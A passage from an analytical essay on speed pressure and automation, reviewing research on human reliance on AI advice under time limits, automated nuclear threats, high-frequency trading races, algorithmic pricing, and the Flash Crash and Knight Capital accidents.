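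Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether time pressure increases reliance. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied on automation less when time was short. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, describes two earlier experiments that help explain the conflict. In one, people saw the AI's recommendation at the start and were less likely to depart from it when rushed. In the other, people made their own decision before seeing the recommendation and were more likely to accept it when they had more time.

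These results are compatible if hurried people tend to keep whichever answer they have first. Time pressure would then increase reliance on the machine only when the machine's answer comes first, as it usually does when software ranks targets or flags payments. Unfortunately, organisations have a good reason to show the machine's answer first. In a third experiment in the same paper, doing so led to faster decisions under time pressure, with similar accuracy.

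*Offloading Score* (2026) nevertheless calls the evidence that time pressure increases reliance "robust" and uses it to check a new measure of how much work people hand to AI. Forty people built web applications with AI tools, half of them in one hour and half in four. A working measure was expected to give the one-hour group higher scores. Because this test assumes that time pressure increases reliance, its results can't also be evidence for that effect.

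An older experiment raises the possibility that hurried people sometimes rely on machines too little. Ismagilova (2023), in *Human technology interaction*, asked 219 people to judge whether pairs of rotated shapes were identical, with either 10 or 17 seconds for each pair. About half had an AI assistant, whose accuracy rose from 50% in the first of four rounds to 70%, 80% and 90% in the others. The participants knew these figures. Out of 40 pairs, they got the following number right on average:

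| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 24.3 | 26.3 |
| 17 seconds | 28.8 | 29.7 |

The AI seems to have helped more when time was short, but the difference between the two gains was not statistically significant. Ismagilova didn't report how often people followed wrong advice. Someone who accepted every suggestion without looking at the shapes would have got about 29 right, more than the average for people who had the AI and 10 seconds, so checking the machine's work made those people's results worse. Delegation can be the right response when time is short if the machine is good enough and people know how good it is, as they did here.

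### Knowledge of AI in a military task

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they completed ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds to identify the aircraft in each. In most of these rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The adviser was described either as thoroughly tested and trained for the task or as still in testing.

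People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more background tended to rely on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compared this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. A short introduction to AI could therefore make operators trust it more without making them better at spotting its errors.

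The top of the curve should be interpreted with caution, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants correctly answered both questions in a quiz about AI. The quiz counted for one fifth of the index of AI background, which relied mainly on how much people had heard about AI and used it. The people who scored highest on the index were therefore mostly experienced users, who may not have known much about how the technology works.

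Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. In trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

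This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training made the difference. The cadets had chosen a military career, had stronger backgrounds in AI and took the survey three years later. They also identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, while the public managed 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to a machine's. The gap remained after the statistical adjustment for practice scores, though a few practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

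Kahn and colleagues also reported that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and concluded that distrust of the AI was far more common than excessive trust. That figure probably counts many people as rejecting advice when they had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and an AI adviser in about 45% of rounds, one would expect roughly 1,580 trials. The analysis has 1,592, so it appears to include trials in which people already agreed with the AI.

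Kahn and colleagues found that cadets and the public, under the same short time limits, differed considerably in how readily they accepted a machine's mistakes. They did not compare decisions made in 7 seconds with decisions made in 10, so their comparison does not show what effect the time limit had.

### Automation as a way to make threats believable

Schelling's argument about commitment suggests why a government might automate a decision even if it had plenty of time. If it visibly gives a machine control of a threatened action, its opponent can no longer hope that someone will lose their nerve at the last moment.

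Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, examined this motive in the case of nuclear weapons. In War on the Rocks, they gave the example of Russia invading Estonia or Poland and threatening to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened. Such a threat would normally be hard to believe, since carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation, but it might become more believable if a computer were set to carry it out. They tested this idea in a survey experiment. They concluded that threats backed by automated launch systems are more credible than threats that leave the launch to people, according to *Automation in nuclear launch systems may increase coercive power of nuclear weapons*, a notice from CERL, a US centre for ethics and law.

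Researchers can tell survey respondents that a launch system is automated, but a real government would have to convince a suspicious enemy that the system exists, that it works and that nobody has kept a secret way to turn it off. A government that was bluffing would make the same claims. Being unable to call off a launch makes the threat persuasive, but it also makes the system dangerous because nobody can correct a false alarm. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore warn that these systems raise the risk of nuclear war.

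If governments delegate decisions to machines to commit themselves to a response, some remedies for competitive speed pressure won't address that motive. Forces that can survive an attack give a government time to think, and an agreement to slow both sides down would do the same, but a government that wants to commit itself in advance doesn't want that time.

### From individuals to organisations

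Little depended on the participants' choices in any of these experiments. The prize for technological supremacy was £2, and no patient's treatment depended on the pathologists' estimates. Higher stakes may not make people check a machine more carefully. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants facing higher stakes took longer to decide. They still tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong, although this difference was not statistically significant. The small stakes in the other experiments could therefore have made reliance on machines look higher or lower than it would be in practice.

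Few of the participants were trained operators either. The pathologists were experts in their field, but as Rosbach and colleagues point out, their usual time pressure comes from a pile of cases, not a ten-second countdown. The experiments were also too short to test Bainbridge's main worry, the loss of skill and attention over months of watching a system that nearly always works. The aircraft experiments tested whether people accept a machine's wrong suggestions, but not the other half of automation bias, which is missing a danger that the machine fails to flag.

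A further difficulty is that organisations divide up decisions that participants made alone. One department buys the system, another decides how many cases each operator must handle, and the operator gets whatever time is left. An experiment can show how a person behaves with ten seconds to decide, but not why an employer allowed only ten, or why an army would accept the 20-second target reviews reported from Gaza.

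Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft to examine whether competition weakens a company's internal ethical review even when the review formally remains in place. Frimpong coded company policies, public statements, news investigations and academic work for signs of competitive pressure and for whether reviewers could delay or change a product. In all four companies, the ethics teams were prominent but often had only an advisory role, and their reviews often faced shorter timelines as competition grew. The evidence includes Google's dismissal of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the departure of safety researchers from OpenAI, and Meta's rapid release of its Llama models. Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft.

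If this is right, competition can use up an organisation's time for judgement long before any operator faces a countdown. But the study describes this possibility better than it proves it. It gives no figures for how long reviews took before and after competition increased. A single researcher coded the documents, all public, and interviewed nobody. Frimpong also chose the companies because they faced strong competition and had known disputes over governance, so the study can't compare them with a developer under less pressure. The sources on Google's dismissals and restructuring date from 2019 to 2021, before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 set off the commercial race that the study mainly describes. A stronger test would compare how many days each company spent reviewing similar products before and after a rival's launch, which would require access to internal records.

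## Market data on the race for speed and on rules that slow it

Stock exchanges keep the kind of internal record that Frimpong's study of AI companies lacked. Their computers log every message from a trading firm, often to the millionth of a second, and the exchange's reply. The logs include failed attempts, so a researcher who obtains them can see who tried to act, who was too late and by how much. Exchanges also change their rules on known dates, which allows before-and-after comparisons that are rarely possible for armies or AI companies.

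### A prize that outlasts the race

Alongside their model of the trading race, Budish, Cramton and Shim examined a futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund that trades in New York, both of which track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. When news moves one price before the other, a fast firm can buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. The median price gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the median profit per trade stayed about the same.

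Competition shortened the time in which a firm could collect the profit from a gap, but did not reduce the profit as it normally would. A firm that took 50 milliseconds to react would have been fast enough for the typical gap in 2005 but far too slow in 2011, when the gap was worth just as much. This fits the model, in which faster reactions do not reduce the profit. A firm therefore needs more speed as its rivals get faster, and it still has a reason to get faster itself. *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) gives the example of a $300 million cable that Spread Networks laid between New York and Chicago in 2010, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13 and was soon obsolete.

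The evidence from this pair stops in 2011, and the gaps between the two products were worth only about $75 million a year. Budish lists dozens of similar pairs, such as gold futures and a fund that holds gold. But profits on a few known pairs are weak evidence of the total for a whole market.

### How to detect a race

Ordinary market data show trades and standing offers, but not orders that arrived too late to trade or cancellations that arrived after someone had taken the offer. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used a full record of messages, including these failed attempts, to find the traders who lost races. The UK's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain the record from the London Stock Exchange. The record contained about 2.2 billion messages about the shares of 350 large companies, from nine weeks between August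 and October 2015.

Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when a group of messages met four conditions:

- At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market.
- Either all of them tried to take an offer, or some tried to take it while others tried to cancel it.
- At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
- They acted at the same time.

The last condition is the difficult one, because no two messages arrive at exactly the same instant. Aquilina and colleagues asked whether the second sender could have been reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and send out the result, and the fastest firms needed at least 29 more to respond. A message that arrived less than about 179 microseconds after the first therefore came too soon to be a reaction to it, and was presumably a reaction to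 the same news. The limit varied with the exchange's processing time, up to a maximum of 500 microseconds.

By this definition, the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the fastest loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. The races in a typical share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day yet accounted for 22% of trading volume. Six firms won 82% of the races, and the same firms did most of the losing.

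These wins often came at the expense of slower firms. In about 90% of races, the winner took the out-of-date offer, and in the rest the winner cancelled it. If every firm were equally fast, the firm that posted the offer would have to face nine rivals to lose that often, but the average race had just over three participants. In at least half of the races, nobody sent a cancellation within 500 microseconds, so the firm that posted the offer was often too slow to take part.

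The average race was worth only about £2, but race profits came to about £53 for every £1 million that investors and firms traded outside races. The effective spread, a standard measure of trading costs, was a little over £300 per £1 million, so Aquilina and colleagues estimated that eliminating the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. They estimated total race profits at about £60 million a year in the UK and $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

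The worldwide figure is the least certain. It assumes that the ratio of race profits to trading volume is the same elsewhere as it was in London, and it ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race. In about a fifth of the races, the winner's trade would have shown a loss after one second, so some of those races may not have been latency arbitrage. The number of races and the winning margins are much more certain because they come directly from the exchange's clock.

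### The race in 2025 and 2026

The London study remains the reference for how common races are, and *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), which analyses public data from the Chicago exchange group CME, still relies on it. Public data can show that two transactions were a few microseconds apart, but not whether two firms were racing, one was reacting to the other, or the exchange's equipment had bunched their orders together. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the events in its data came too soon after the previous event to be reactions to it. Frequent racing would produce this pattern, but so would some coincidences.

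Reaction times are easier to measure, and they have continued to fall. In February 2025, the fastest firms at Eurex, a derivatives exchange owned by Deutsche Börse, responded to a price update within 2.83 microseconds. That is about a tenth of the minimum in London ten years earlier, though the comparison is rough because the two exchanges have different equipment. Nearly all of the 2.83 microseconds is the time a signal takes to pass through Eurex's own network. According to Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025), about ten firms add less than 43 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) of their own.

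In *Nanosecond Microstructure*, Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp studied futures on the Euro STOXX 50 share index from January to August 2025 and found two distinct groups of fast traders. One used specialised chips that can follow only simple rules, and typically responded in 0.11 to 0.12 microseconds. The other used more sophisticated software and took 4.4 to 4.8 microseconds, but its actions better predicted the price 15 seconds later. Taibi and colleagues identified the groups by reaction time alone, assuming that each action was a response to the latest trade, so they may have misclassified some traders. Still, their results suggest that firms have sacrificed some of their machines' ability to judge for speed.

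Some firms start sending an order before they know whether they want to trade. A price update reaches a firm as a stream of bits, and the price and quantity can arrive up to 100 nanoseconds after the first bits. Waiting for them could lose the race, so the firm begins its order when the first bits arrive and reads the rest of the update while the order is going out. If the update is uninteresting, the firm redirects the half-sent message to a dead address. Eurex set up this address in July 2020 because false starts were putting a heavy load on its system.

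Trading firms now compete over a few nanoseconds. Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm, alleged that rivals were streaming malformed data to Eurex in advance, so that they had already sent part of each order when news arrived. It put the advantage at up to 6.4 nanoseconds and the possible cost to other traders at up to €100 million, according to Global Trading's *Eurex's frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*. Eurex maintained that the practice complied with its rules, and a German court rejected Mosaic's case on procedural grounds. Eurex then announced that its message limits would also cover this kind of data from 20 April 2026, and traders expected the change to end the practice.

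The race also strains the exchanges. During one burst at Eurex in February 2025, messages arrived at 8 million a second, while the computer that matches buyers with sellers handled about 300,000 a second. At those rates, a burst lasting a ten-thousandth of a second takes almost 3 milliseconds to clear, and a firm trying to withdraw an offer has to wait in the queue. A faster exchange may not help for long. *The World's Fastest Matching Engine Algorithm* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a faster exchange leads its customers to react faster, which makes the next burst sharper.

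### What investors have gained

Overall, investors have still benefited from automated trading. Aquilina and colleagues, who criticize the race, accept that trading became clearly cheaper as computers replaced people on exchange floors. But most of the fall in costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms competed over microseconds. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of the field, also cites early evidence that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices.

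Investors seem to gain when the firms that post offers become faster, and to lose when the firms that pick off those offers do. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) collects several estimates. In Sweden, effective spreads fell by 2.0% when the firms that post offers could buy a faster connection to the exchange. In Japan, they fell by 10% after an upgrade that made the exchange faster. In the United States, they fell by 2.6% when rain or snow disrupted some of the latency arbitrage.

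These estimates do not show what share of the long-run fall in costs was due to speed. But the estimates and the timing of that fall suggest that most of the benefit came from giving the work to computers, and much less from each firm's effort to have a faster computer than its rivals. An organisation can have good reasons to automate a decision even if it has no good reason to compete on speed.

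### Pricing software in shops and petrol stations

Retailers also compete on reaction speed, but over hours or days. Brown and MacKay, whose model showed how a slower seller could gain from a rival's speed, collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large American online retailers over about a year and a half. Two retailers could change a price within the hour, one changed prices daily, and two changed them weekly. The daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one for the same products, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

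Brown and MacKay's model predicts this pattern. By fitting it to the data, they estimated that the software raised average prices by about 5%. That estimate depends on the model being right, and the retailers differed in more than pricing speed. For example, customers may pay extra for a familiar shop or quicker delivery.

Assad, Clark, Ershov and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, which must report their price changes to the authorities. No public record shows which stations use pricing software, so the researchers looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how soon it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifts happened at about the same time. Many stations met this test from 2017, when the software became widely available.

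Margins rose by about 9% at stations that adopted the software and had local competitors, but did not rise at adopters without competitors. In places with exactly two stations, the average margin rose by about 28% if both adopted the software and did not change if only one did. The increase took around a year to appear, which suggests that the programs, or the people who set them, gradually learned not to undercut each other.

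In Brown and MacKay's simplest example, prices came back down once both sellers were equally fast. The German result is closer to their other case, in which both sellers commit to software that responds to the other's price. German drivers paid for the automation, whereas in London the slower trading firms lost money too. The German evidence is indirect, since a station could also change its prices more often because it has a new manager, but the stations do not appear to have been in a race that left both rivals worse off.

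### Taiwan's switch from batches to continuous trading

Taiwan's stock exchange had long executed orders in batches, one every five seconds, but switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. Indriawan and colleagues used the switch to test Budish, Cramton and Shim's proposal in reverse. They compared Taiwan's 100 largest shares with similar shares in South Korea, whose early experience of the pandemic was similar. Their main analysis compared November 2019 through January 2020 with May through July 2020, leaving out the worst of the market panic.

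They divided the cost of trading, called the effective spread, into price impact and the realised spread. Suppose the midpoint between the best buying and selling offers is 100.00, and an investor buys at 100.10. The effective spread is twice the difference, or 0.20. If the midpoint rises to 100.04 within 15 seconds, the price impact is twice that rise, or 0.08. Price impact is a cost to the seller, and it grows when fast traders trade against out-of-date offers. The remaining 0.12 is the realised spread, which covers the seller's other costs and profit.

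The table gives these measures in hundredths of a percent of the share price. The last column adjusts for changes in Korea and for differences in volume, volatility and trade size. Its figures come from separate estimates, so they do not add up exactly.

| | Batches | Continuous trading | Adjusted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price impact | 4.66 | 8.43 | +36.4% |
| Realised spread | 17.73 | 15.07 | −10.9% |
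| Effective spread | 22.38 | 23.50 | +5.1% |

The large rise in price impact matches the theory, but investors' total costs rose much less because the realised spread fell. In the less heavily traded shares, that fall fully offset the rise in price impact. Total trading volume rose, and prices did not become clearly more accurate. The old interval was five seconds, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether batches as short as a tenth of a second would be long enough to protect the firms posting offers.

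Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compared Taiwan with Hong Kong instead and reached the opposite conclusion, that continuous trading narrowed spreads and made prices more stable. Citadel Securities is a trading firm with an interest in the answer, and Hong Kong had a political crisis in 2020, so the Korean comparison is more convincing. But both comparisons rely on a single switch at the start of a pandemic, and a 5% difference is small enough for the choice of comparison market to matter.

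### Speed bumps

Other exchanges have kept continuous trading and added a speed bump, a short deliberate delay. A symmetric speed bump delays every message equally, so it doesn't change which one arrives first. An asymmetric speed bump delays orders that would take an existing offer but not cancellations, which gives the firm that posted the offer time to withdraw it.

*Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) compared symmetric and asymmetric speed bumps in a laboratory market where participants could pay for faster technology. Symmetric speed bumps made no difference to participants' spending on speed. Asymmetric ones reduced it by an average of 20%, so most of the spending remained.

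Evidence from real exchanges mostly favours asymmetric delays. Eurex introduced a delay of 1 or 3 milliseconds in 2019. In *Securing Passive Liquidity*, Le Moign (2024) compared trades in French share options on Eurex and a rival platform before and after the change, and found that liquidity improved on both. If the rival's improvement was a side effect of the delay, a simple comparison between the two platforms would understate how much the delay helped. *Adverse Selection, Speed Bumps and Asset Market Quality* reports that longer delays on the betting exchange Betfair narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices and increased betting volume.

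Peng, Guo and Meng compared the American exchange IEX, which delays most orders by 350 microseconds, with nine other exchanges in early 2017. For shares of small and medium-sized companies, IEX was among the exchanges where prices moved least against the firms posting offers. This evidence is weaker because traders choose where to send their orders, and those who choose IEX may differ from the rest.

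In 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began delaying most incoming orders by a random 1 to 3 milliseconds. The Bank of Canada's *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018) found no evidence that this affected trading costs across the Canadian market. TSX Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the delay.

Asymmetric delays can also hurt ordinary investors. Suppose a pension fund splits a large purchase among several exchanges. A fast firm that sees the first parts trade elsewhere can withdraw its offer on the delayed exchange before the rest of the fund's order arrives. The firm then uses a delay meant to protect against latency arbitrage to avoid trading with a genuine customer.

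### Why exchanges rarely slow trading themselves

If slower trading would save investors money, an exchange that offered it should attract more of them. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) explains that so few large exchanges have tried because slowing trading would threaten their income from selling speed. American exchanges compete fiercely for trades and earn an average of only $0.0001 per share from each side. They can charge much more for speed because each controls access to its own computers. Only Nasdaq, for example, can rent out space next to Nasdaq's computers. In 2015, the three main American exchange groups earned $675 million to $790 million from fast data and connections, several times their income from trading fees. If income from speed grew by 10% a year, it would have reached $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion by 2022.

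In their model, the first exchange to adopt batches would do well, because investors would move to it and it could charge them part of what they saved. Its rivals would then copy it, competition would push trading fees back down, and no exchange could sell speed any more. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but an unusual one, because the exchanges can avoid the bad outcome for themselves by all keeping continuous trading, at investors' expense.

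Exchanges may also prefer continuous trading because they earn money from volume. In Taiwan, volume rose after the switch. The American exchange group Cboe got permission in 2021 to run batch auctions on one of its smaller exchanges, but it planned to keep continuous trading alongside them.

A regulator could require every exchange to trade in batches. Budish, Lee and Shim also suggest a milder approach: temporarily protecting the first exchange that switches against imitators. In their model, a small push could be enough because investors would choose the new design once an exchange offered it. This prediction is largely untested because hardly any large exchange has tried batch trading.

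### Circuit breakers and the rush before a halt

Circuit breakers work on a much longer timescale. They let trading run at full speed until a price moves too far, then pause it for minutes or longer so that people can find out what is happening. But traders who expect a pause may hurry to sell before it begins. Subrahmanyam's model in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) showed how this rush could push prices towards the limit and make a halt more likely, which economists call the magnet effect.

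China appears to have had a severe case in January 2016. A new rule paused share trading for 15 minutes if the main index moved by 5%, and closed the market for the day if it moved by 7%. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the index fell by 5%, and the fall reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January, the index fell by 5% again, and the fall reached 7% about two minutes after the pause. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, so the episode does not prove that the rule caused the rush, but the prospect of the market closing for the day gave them a strong reason to sell quickly.

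Studies of individual shares have found mixed evidence that prices speed up as they approach a limit. Cho, Russell, Tiao and colleagues (2003), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, used intraday prices from Taiwan, where a share could not rise or fall by more than 7% in a day. Prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence for the lower limit was weak. Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, did not find this pattern in Spain. A Spanish share that reached its limit went into an auction lasting a few minutes and then resumed trading, so traders had less reason to fear missing their chance to trade.

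The American experience in March 2020 also suggests that a short pause need not cause a rush. The market fell by 7% on four days that month, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes. It never reached the next threshold, 13%. A working group of exchanges and other firms later judged that the halts had calmed trading, though its members were assessing their own rule and nobody can know what prices would have done without it. The gap between the first and second thresholds was also wider than in China, at six percentage points instead of two.

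The Taiwan Stock Exchange (TWSE) uses a milder rule for individual shares. It postpones matching if a trade's price would be more than 3.5% away from the average over the previous five minutes. Because the reference price keeps moving, traders have no fixed level to race towards. But a share price can fall a long way without triggering the pause if it falls steadily.

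## Accident investigations in trading and cyber defence

Most of the market evidence so far describes ordinary trading. Accident investigations cover the rare days when automated systems went badly wrong, and investigators can often examine software, internal messages and staff decisions that outsiders never see. Three well-documented cases are the American stock market's Flash Crash in 2010, the trading firm Knight Capital's heavy losses in 2012 and the worldwide computer outage caused by the security company CrowdStrike in 2024.

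### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about 20 minutes, though no news could explain it. Staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index that was then worth about $50,000. Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York the standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a fund company, which officials later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 contracts as protection against a further fall in the shares it held. The program's target was to sell an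 amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. Fast trading firms are probably among the first buyers. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The fast firms sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have built up. The price falls by about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The fast firms trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls by another 1.7%. |
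| 2:45:28 | The Chicago exchange's computers pause E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover. |
| 2:46 to 2:50 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fall from $39.98 to one cent and return to $39.51. |
| 2:51 | The program finishes selling. |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices. |

Waddell & Reed had made a sale of this size before, combining manual trading with programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, but only 20 minutes this time. No rival set the company's deadline, and even if it wanted to finish before the stock market closed at 4:00, it could have taken more than four times as long.

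The 9% rule was dangerous because the program's own sales could increase the volume it was following. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone else trades 20,000 contracts a minute. If each contract the program sells changes hands only once, its sales settle at about 2,000 a minute. If fast firms resell each one five more times, its sales settle at about 3,900. If each contract changed hands more than about 11 times, its sales would grow every minute without limit. The rule relied on heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers, but much of that trading was the same contracts being resold.

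A second crisis began in individual shares just as the E-mini was recovering. Many firms' programs stopped automatically because prices had moved beyond preset limits, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. They reasonably asked whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. While they considered these questions, hardly any buyers were left. Some firms traded by hand but could keep up with only a few companies' shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

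Orders to sell at the market price were then matched with quotes that firms had posted at absurd prices only to meet a duty to quote continuously. According to the regulators' report, over 20,000 trades were priced at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges and an industry regulator agreed to cancel these trades. Still, more than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

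### What caused the crash

The regulators blamed the combination of a nervous market, a large sale that ignored price, and other programs' responses to that sale. The timing of the sale complicates this account, because the program sold faster while the price was rising. It sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, at 2,700 a minute, and the other 40,000 afterwards, as the price rose, at roughly 7,000 a minute. Fast selling alone was therefore not enough to push the price down, and the number of willing buyers must have mattered at least as much.

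*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used records identifying the account behind every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it to examine how traders' holdings moved with the price from second to second. This relationship changed during the crash for the slower market makers but not for the fast firms. The two groups' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund company wanted to sell. They could pass contracts around quickly, but they couldn't hold many until longer-term buyers arrived.

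The finding that the fast firms behaved as usual does not clear them of blame. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these firms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The firms routinely took the last few contracts on offer at a price just before the price moved. On a calm day this speeds up a price change by a few milliseconds, but when nearly everyone is selling it can deepen the fall. A program can therefore pass every test on normal days and still be dangerous in a crisis without changing its behaviour. The regulators based part of their account on an early version of this paper, so the two do not independently confirm each other.

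In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader in London, with placing large orders that he never meant to carry out, and alleged that this had contributed to the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) tested the allegation in *The Flash Crash*, which has the same title as the earlier paper. They used every message about the E-mini, which let them examine orders as well as completed trades. They estimated that orders of the size and kind Sarao placed would lower the price by at most 0.000135% over the next five seconds. The price fell by about 5% before the pause.

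That makes Sarao an unlikely cause, but the estimate is an average over 34 days, and the same orders might have had more effect when buyers were scarce. The year of home detention he received in January 2020, after what prosecutors described as extraordinary cooperation, doesn't show whether he caused the crash either. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported only that his trades "may have contributed" to it.

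Aldrich and colleagues also built a simulation in which two fast traders sell whenever the price drops twice in a row. When ordinary participants took 80% of the turns, none of 100 simulated markets crashed. When their share was 50%, 53 crashed, and adding selling pressure like Waddell & Reed's raised that to 68. The simulation shows that a crash could happen without news. It isn't evidence that real firms followed such a rule, because the researchers designed the rule so that falling prices would trigger more selling.

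It is also uncertain whether the five-second pause ended the crash, though the price turned soon afterwards. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that a public price feed had been mixing current trades with trades reported up to 90 seconds late. The mixing began at 2:42:46, close to the start of the steepest fall, and could have led programs to withdraw. One part of their draft puts the start of the recovery about 15 seconds after the pause ended, when the late prices briefly stopped, but another part has prices rebounding almost immediately after the pause. They treat the price feed as a possible cause or a possible symptom, which seems about right.

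Another explanation is that the link between Chicago's E-mini futures and the matching fund in New York failed. Normally, when E-minis become cheap relative to the fund, firms that trade on price gaps buy them and sell the fund to buyers in New York. INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, an article by the economist Bart Zhou Yueshen, describes his research with Albert Menkveld, which found that this link broke shortly before the crash. Waddell & Reed then had to rely on buyers in Chicago alone, and lost an estimated $98.6 million to $229.8 million through poor prices. In *The Flash Crash*, the third paper of that name, Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. Prices were already falling when the link broke, so the break may have been partly a result of the crash.

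CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, told the US Senate two weeks after the crash that its markets had functioned properly. The company had an interest in this conclusion, but it was right in the narrow sense that the pause worked as designed and the selling program followed its instructions. The crash came from tight coupling between programs written by different firms, none of which knew what the others' programs would do.

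### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The accident at Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of American share trading, involved a single firm and a clear programming error. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error back nine years. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. It contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not check whether Power Peg still worked.

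On 3 July 2012, the SEC approved a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight wrote new code so its customers could take part. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. On 27 July, Knight began installing the code in stages on eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

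At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system began sending staff e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When trading started, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter that should have stopped it was gone. From 212 customer orders, the router produced over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed $3.15 billion of other shares that it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million.

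Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits, lagged when trading was heavy and could not stop orders. The positions were building up in an account that also held trades from other sources, which made the cause hard to find. Technicians tried to fix the problem while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

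Knight's $460 million loss, spread over 45 minutes, averages about $10 million a minute. At that rate, a five-minute discussion of what was wrong cost about $50 million, and a wrong guess cost more. The true cost varied from minute to minute, and Knight realised the loss only when it got rid of the shares, but the average is a fair guide to what human diagnosis cost while the machine was running.

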